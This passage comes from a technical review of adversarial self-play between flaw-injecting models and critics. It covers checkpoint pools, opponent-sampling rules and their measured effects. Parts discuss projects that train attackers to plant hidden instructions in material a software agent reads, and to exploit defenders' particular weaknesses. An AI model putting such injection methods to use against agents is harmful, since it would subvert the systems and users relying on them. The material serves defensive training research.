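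No study of injectors and critics appears to have compared a rule like this with a fixed update ratio. Kim and colleagues suggest future work on schedules that decide when to update each side. For now, a fixed schedule with short turns is easier to justify, with pausing reserved for when one side keeps a reliably measured lead over several rounds.

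## Training against earlier checkpoints

When one side is ahead, a trainer can replace it with an earlier checkpoint in some matches instead of pausing its training. The weaker side then wins more often, and the stronger side can keep training in the other matches.

### SPC's second round

The second round of SPC is the most direct test of balance between an injector and a critic. Chen and colleagues had injector 1, the injector from the first round, play both the equally trained critic 1 and critic 0, the critic's starting version. They tried training the critic on second-round data from each game, mixed in both cases with the first-round data.

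| Game that supplied the new data | Injector win rate | Critic's ProcessBench score afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Injector 1 against critic 1 | 13.2% | 72.0% |
| Injector 1 against critic 0 | 32.5% | 77.7% |

The critic scored 76.8% after the first round. The lopsided game lowered that score by 4.8 points and the closer game raised it by 0.9, so most of the benefit of balance here came from preventing the drop.

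The 0.9-point gain could easily be chance. The test has 3,400 steps, so the standard error is about 0.7 points for each score and about 1 point for the difference between two scores. The gain is more convincing on PRM800K, where the critic's average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.8%. On DeltaBench it rose from 58.8% to 60.5%. Chen and colleagues give no scores on those two benchmarks for the critic from the lopsided game.

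The gap of 5.7 points between the two critics is too large to blame on the choice of test steps. But the win rate may not be the only thing that differed between them:

- For the closer game, Chen and colleagues trained critic 0 on the data from both rounds, and their released code does the same. They don't say which checkpoint they started from for the lopsided game, though they describe the result as a drop from 76.8%, which suggests critic 1.
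- The closer game used about 6,400 samples from the first round and 6,800 from the second. They give no figures for the lopsided game.
- They report one result for each game and mention no repeated training runs.

The starting checkpoint matters because training on repeated data or on another model's verdicts could harm the critic at any win rate. In the closer game, critic 0 wrote the verdicts in both rounds and was also the model trained on them. This isn't possible in the lopsided game. If training continued from critic 1, the critic went through the first-round data a second time. If it restarted from critic 0, the second-round verdicts came from a different model.

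Chen and colleagues suggest that the decline is "possibly due to overfitting", and that such an unbalanced game might keep the critic from learning anything new. If the critic only stopped learning, the score would stay near 76.8%, but overfitting could lower it.

Imbalance may have made overfitting more likely, though. Half of the critic's training samples are wrong verdicts. Collecting 1,000 missed flaws takes about 7,600 verdicts on flawed steps when the critic misses 13.2% of flaws, and about 3,100 when it misses 32.5%. Without the extra games, the wrong verdicts would have to come from a smaller set of flaws or from false alarms on correct steps. Too many false alarms in the data would train the critic to accept more work, including flawed work.

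A cleaner experiment would train both critic 0 and critic 1 on equal amounts of data from each game, with several runs of each combination. SPC provides good reason to be wary of a second round at a 13% win rate, but much weaker evidence that a closer game improves a critic.

### Which side's old checkpoints help

Old critics and old injectors do different jobs, and which one restores the balance depends on who is ahead.

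| | Old critics, as opponents for the current injector | Old injectors, as opponents for the current critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critic ahead | Give the injector wins to learn from | Are usually even easier for the critic, and only guard it against forgetting |
| Injector ahead | Are usually even easier for the injector, and only guard it against forgetting | Give the critic flaws it can catch |

In SPC, the critic was ahead of the injector, and training the injector against an older critic let it win more often. Training the critic against an older injector would not have improved the balance, because critic 1 missed only 12.1% of injector 0's flaws.

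Training against an earlier checkpoint helps the current model, while the checkpoint normally stays frozen. If injector 1 plays critic 0, the injector gets useful rewards, but critic 1 has no attempts of its own to learn from. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by making critic 0 the learner again. In effect, they discarded the first round's training and repeated it with twice the data, half of it from a better injector. A trainer who wants to keep critic 1 can use critic 0 only as an opponent for the injector, then bring critic 1 back once the injector has improved.

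Training the injector against an earlier critic assumes that errors that get past that critic will also get past the current one, but in SPC's cross-play matches they mostly didn't. The injector beats an earlier critic partly by exploiting weaknesses that the current critic no longer has. It therefore also needs some matches against the current critic, even if it loses most of them.

The other reason to keep old opponents is that an agent can forget how to beat them. DeepMind, quoted by Inverse, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays rock meets one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then another that plays rock, so each version beats the last without any overall improvement. An injector could similarly move from sign errors to unit errors as the critic learns to catch each, then return to sign errors once the critic has stopped checking for them. Kirchner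 and colleagues protect their verifier against this by training it on a mixture of solutions from all earlier provers.

### Choosing opponents from a pool

A trainer who saves many checkpoints needs a rule for choosing opponents from them. The simplest is uniform sampling, which gives every checkpoint the same chance. It protects well against forgetting, but the newest checkpoint plays less often as the pool grows. With 50 checkpoints, it appears in only 2% of matches.

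OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing itself, played a fixed share of its games against past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets the rest. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

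Within the 20%, the choice of opponent depended on a quality score for each past version, with higher scores leading to more games. If the current agent won, the past opponent's score fell by

η / (N pᵢ)

where η is 0.01, N is the number of past opponents and pᵢ is the chance of drawing opponent i. If the past opponent won, its score didn't change. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that some opponents play more often than others. Suppose the current agent beats opponent i with probability x. Each time the system draws a past opponent, the expected fall in that opponent's score is

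pᵢ × x × η / (N pᵢ) = ηx / N

so the scores of opponents that the agent always beats fall fastest, however rarely those opponents play. Every 10 iterations, the current agent joined the pool with the highest score in it.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used the win rates directly. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes the game as having a vast space of strategies that beat one another in cycles, which plain self-play handles badly. AlphaStar's method, prioritized fictitious self-play, gives each opponent a weight based on x, the learner's chance of beating it, and draws opponents in proportion to their weights. It has two weightings:

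- (1 − x)^p favors the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger exponent p concentrates more of the matches on them.
- x(1 − x), the same formula as one of the difficulty rewards, favors opponents near the learner's own level and gives no matches to those that the learner always or never beats.

SPC's injector 1 shows how much the choice matters. Its win rates are 13.2% against critic 1 and 32.5% against critic 0, so under the second weighting the two critics get

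0.132 × 0.868 ≈ 0.115 and 0.325 × 0.675 ≈ 0.219

The weights add up to 0.334, so critic 1 gets about 34% of the matches and critic 0 about 66%. Other rules give quite different results:

| Rule | Matches against critic 1 | Matches against critic 0 | Injector's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% latest, 20% past | 80% | 20% | 17.1% |
| (1 − x)² | 62% | 38% | 20.5% |
| 1 − x | 56% | 44% | 21.6% |
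| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 22.9% |
| x(1 − x) | 34% | 66% | 25.9% |

The (1 − x)^p weighting pairs a struggling injector with the critic it can hardly ever fool, which is the opposite of what it needs. This weighting suits the side that is ahead, because it concentrates that side's matches on the opponents that still give it trouble. The x(1 − x) weighting suits the side that is behind, and the two sides can use different weightings in the same game.

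Under x(1 − x) weighting, an opponent with a measured win rate of exactly 0 or 1 never plays again, so the measurement is never corrected if it was wrong or goes out of date. An injector with a true win rate of 5% has a 36% chance of losing 20 games in a row and being measured at 0. Giving every opponent a small minimum weight keeps them all in play.

With only two opponents, a trainer can skip the weights and solve for the share of matches that the old one should play:

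share = (target − win rate against the current opponent) / (win rate against the old one − win rate against the current one)

To raise injector 1's overall win rate to 20%, critic 0 would have to play (20 − 13.2) / (32.5 − 13.2), or about 35%, of the matches. This share should shrink as the injector catches up.

### What recent projects do

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*. Their attacker hides instructions in the material that a software agent reads, and the defender is an agent that must finish its task without following them. Both start from the same 9-billion-parameter model. On the tasks that include an attack, the matches divide as follows:

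| Attacker | Defender | Share of matches | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 40% | Both |
| Old | Current | 25% | The defender |
| Current | Old | 25% | The attacker |
| Fixed templates | Current | 10% | The defender |

Each role has four slots for old checkpoints. The system saves a candidate every 10 versions and may change the pool every 20. A new candidate occupies a trial slot until it has played at least 32 scored matches in each of seven task areas, or at least 224 in all. Its chance of a regular slot then depends on its average reward, so the pool favors strong old opponents. This preference is closer to AlphaStar's (1 − x)^p weighting than to x(1 − x), and it might not suit an injector that is far behind.

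Zhang and colleagues also tested whose history matters, with one training run for each version:

| Old opponents in training | Tasks the defender completed safely | Attacker's success against the untrained defender | Attacker's success against the trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 57.4% | 27.4% |
| Old attackers only | 52.2% | 58.2% | 27.7% |
| Old defenders only | 52.7% | 63.1% | 29.2% |
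| Both | 54.1% | 65.7% | 29.8% |

Old defenders helped the attacker most, as expected given that the defender was ahead for most of this training. Extra practice doesn't explain the gain, because the attacker took part in 90% of the matches whether training included old defenders only or no old opponents. However, the attacker's advantage was 5.7 points against the untrained defender and only 1.8 against the trained one. The gains of SPC's injector also transferred poorly to a newer opponent.

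The defender gained less. Training it against both kinds of old opponent, rather than neither, added 28 safe completions out of 1,187. That is little more than one standard error, and a second training run might well give a different ranking.

The old checkpoints were not much weaker than the current ones, which may be why the effects were modest. During the last third of training, the current attacker's success rate was about 4 points higher against old defenders than against the current one. In the first third, old attackers did slightly better than the current attacker. A checkpoint's age therefore doesn't reliably indicate its strength, and a trainer should measure each old opponent's win rate before using it to rebalance a game.

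The stored attackers seem to have been more valuable as a way to produce demonstrations for the defender. After the game, Zhang and colleagues used them to challenge two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. Safe completion reached 75.4%, compared with 65.0% when the same number of demonstrations came from fixed attacks. The test attacks came from an attacker trained in the same game, which favors the demonstrations made with stored attackers, and the comparison doesn't show whether old attackers were better for this than the newest one. Still, someone training a critic could try a similar method, in which a stronger model critiques flaws from several generations of injector for the critic to imitate.

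Hashmi and colleagues store attacks from earlier rounds rather than earlier versions of the attacker. They aim to train the agent on a mixture of 50% new attacks, 25% stored attacks and 25% clean tasks. They discard the old results and have the current agent attempt every stored attack again, so the rewards reflect its current ability.

The first adversarial round, which had no earlier attacks to draw on, slightly lowered the agent's completion rate, from 54.3% to 53.7% under attack and from 79.3% to 77.3% without attacks. After two more rounds, the rates rose to 57.5% and 81.3%. The gain under attack was 5.8 points against the first round's attacker, but only 2.5 against the second and 1.1 against the third. This pattern fits the idea that replaying old attacks prevents forgetting, since the first attacker's attacks could appear in all three rounds, but scores vary by several points between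 evaluation runs, and no comparison run left out the old attacks.

GPT-Red varies its opponents by using many models at once. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, the attacker learned to look for each one's particular weakness. For example, when they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found against one often failed against the others.

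Wallace and colleagues give no figures comparing one defender with many, so the size of the benefit is unknown. GPT-Red's attacker can try its attacks on the defender several times before submitting one, which lets it work out which defender it faces. An injector that writes a single flaw without such trials can't identify its critic, so it can't adapt to it. A mixed pool would instead push the injector toward flaws that fool many critics. That may be just as good for training, but it isn't the mechanism Wallace and colleagues describe.

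### What a pool costs

Storing old checkpoints is a minor expense. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 14 gigabytes, so 50 checkpoints take up 700 gigabytes. Running them is more expensive because every opponent in use must be loaded in GPU memory. In *CoER*, old checkpoints occupied 16 of the 40 GPUs that generated matches.

Old injectors can take much less compute and storage to use than old critics. An injector's flaw doesn't depend on how the critic responds, so a trainer can save the flaws as text and delete the model, though the deleted model can't produce new ones. The trainer has to keep an old critic as a working model because the current injector keeps writing flaws that the critic has never judged. When the critic is ahead, the checkpoints that would restore the balance are old critics, so correcting the imbalance takes more compute and storage than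 when the injector is ahead.

Old opponents also become less useful as training continues. An early critic may reward the injector for tricks that any current critic would catch, in which case the injector's win rate will look healthy even though the flaws it inserts are not improving. If cross-play tests show the win rate rising only against the old critic, trainers should use that critic less often or remove it from the pool.

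Training on matches that one side has already mastered wastes compute. Suppose a critic catches old flaws 99% of the time and makes eight attempts at each. If a fifth of its training goes to such flaws, about 18% of all its attempts will fall in groups where all eight succeed, which provide no training signal. Testing the critic once on each of 50 stored flaws after every round takes less compute. At a 99% catch rate, it should miss none or one. If it misses ten, it has started to forget, and those flaws should go back into training. The same budget could also cover some natural errors that old injectors can't supply, like the reference bugs in Anchored Self-Play.
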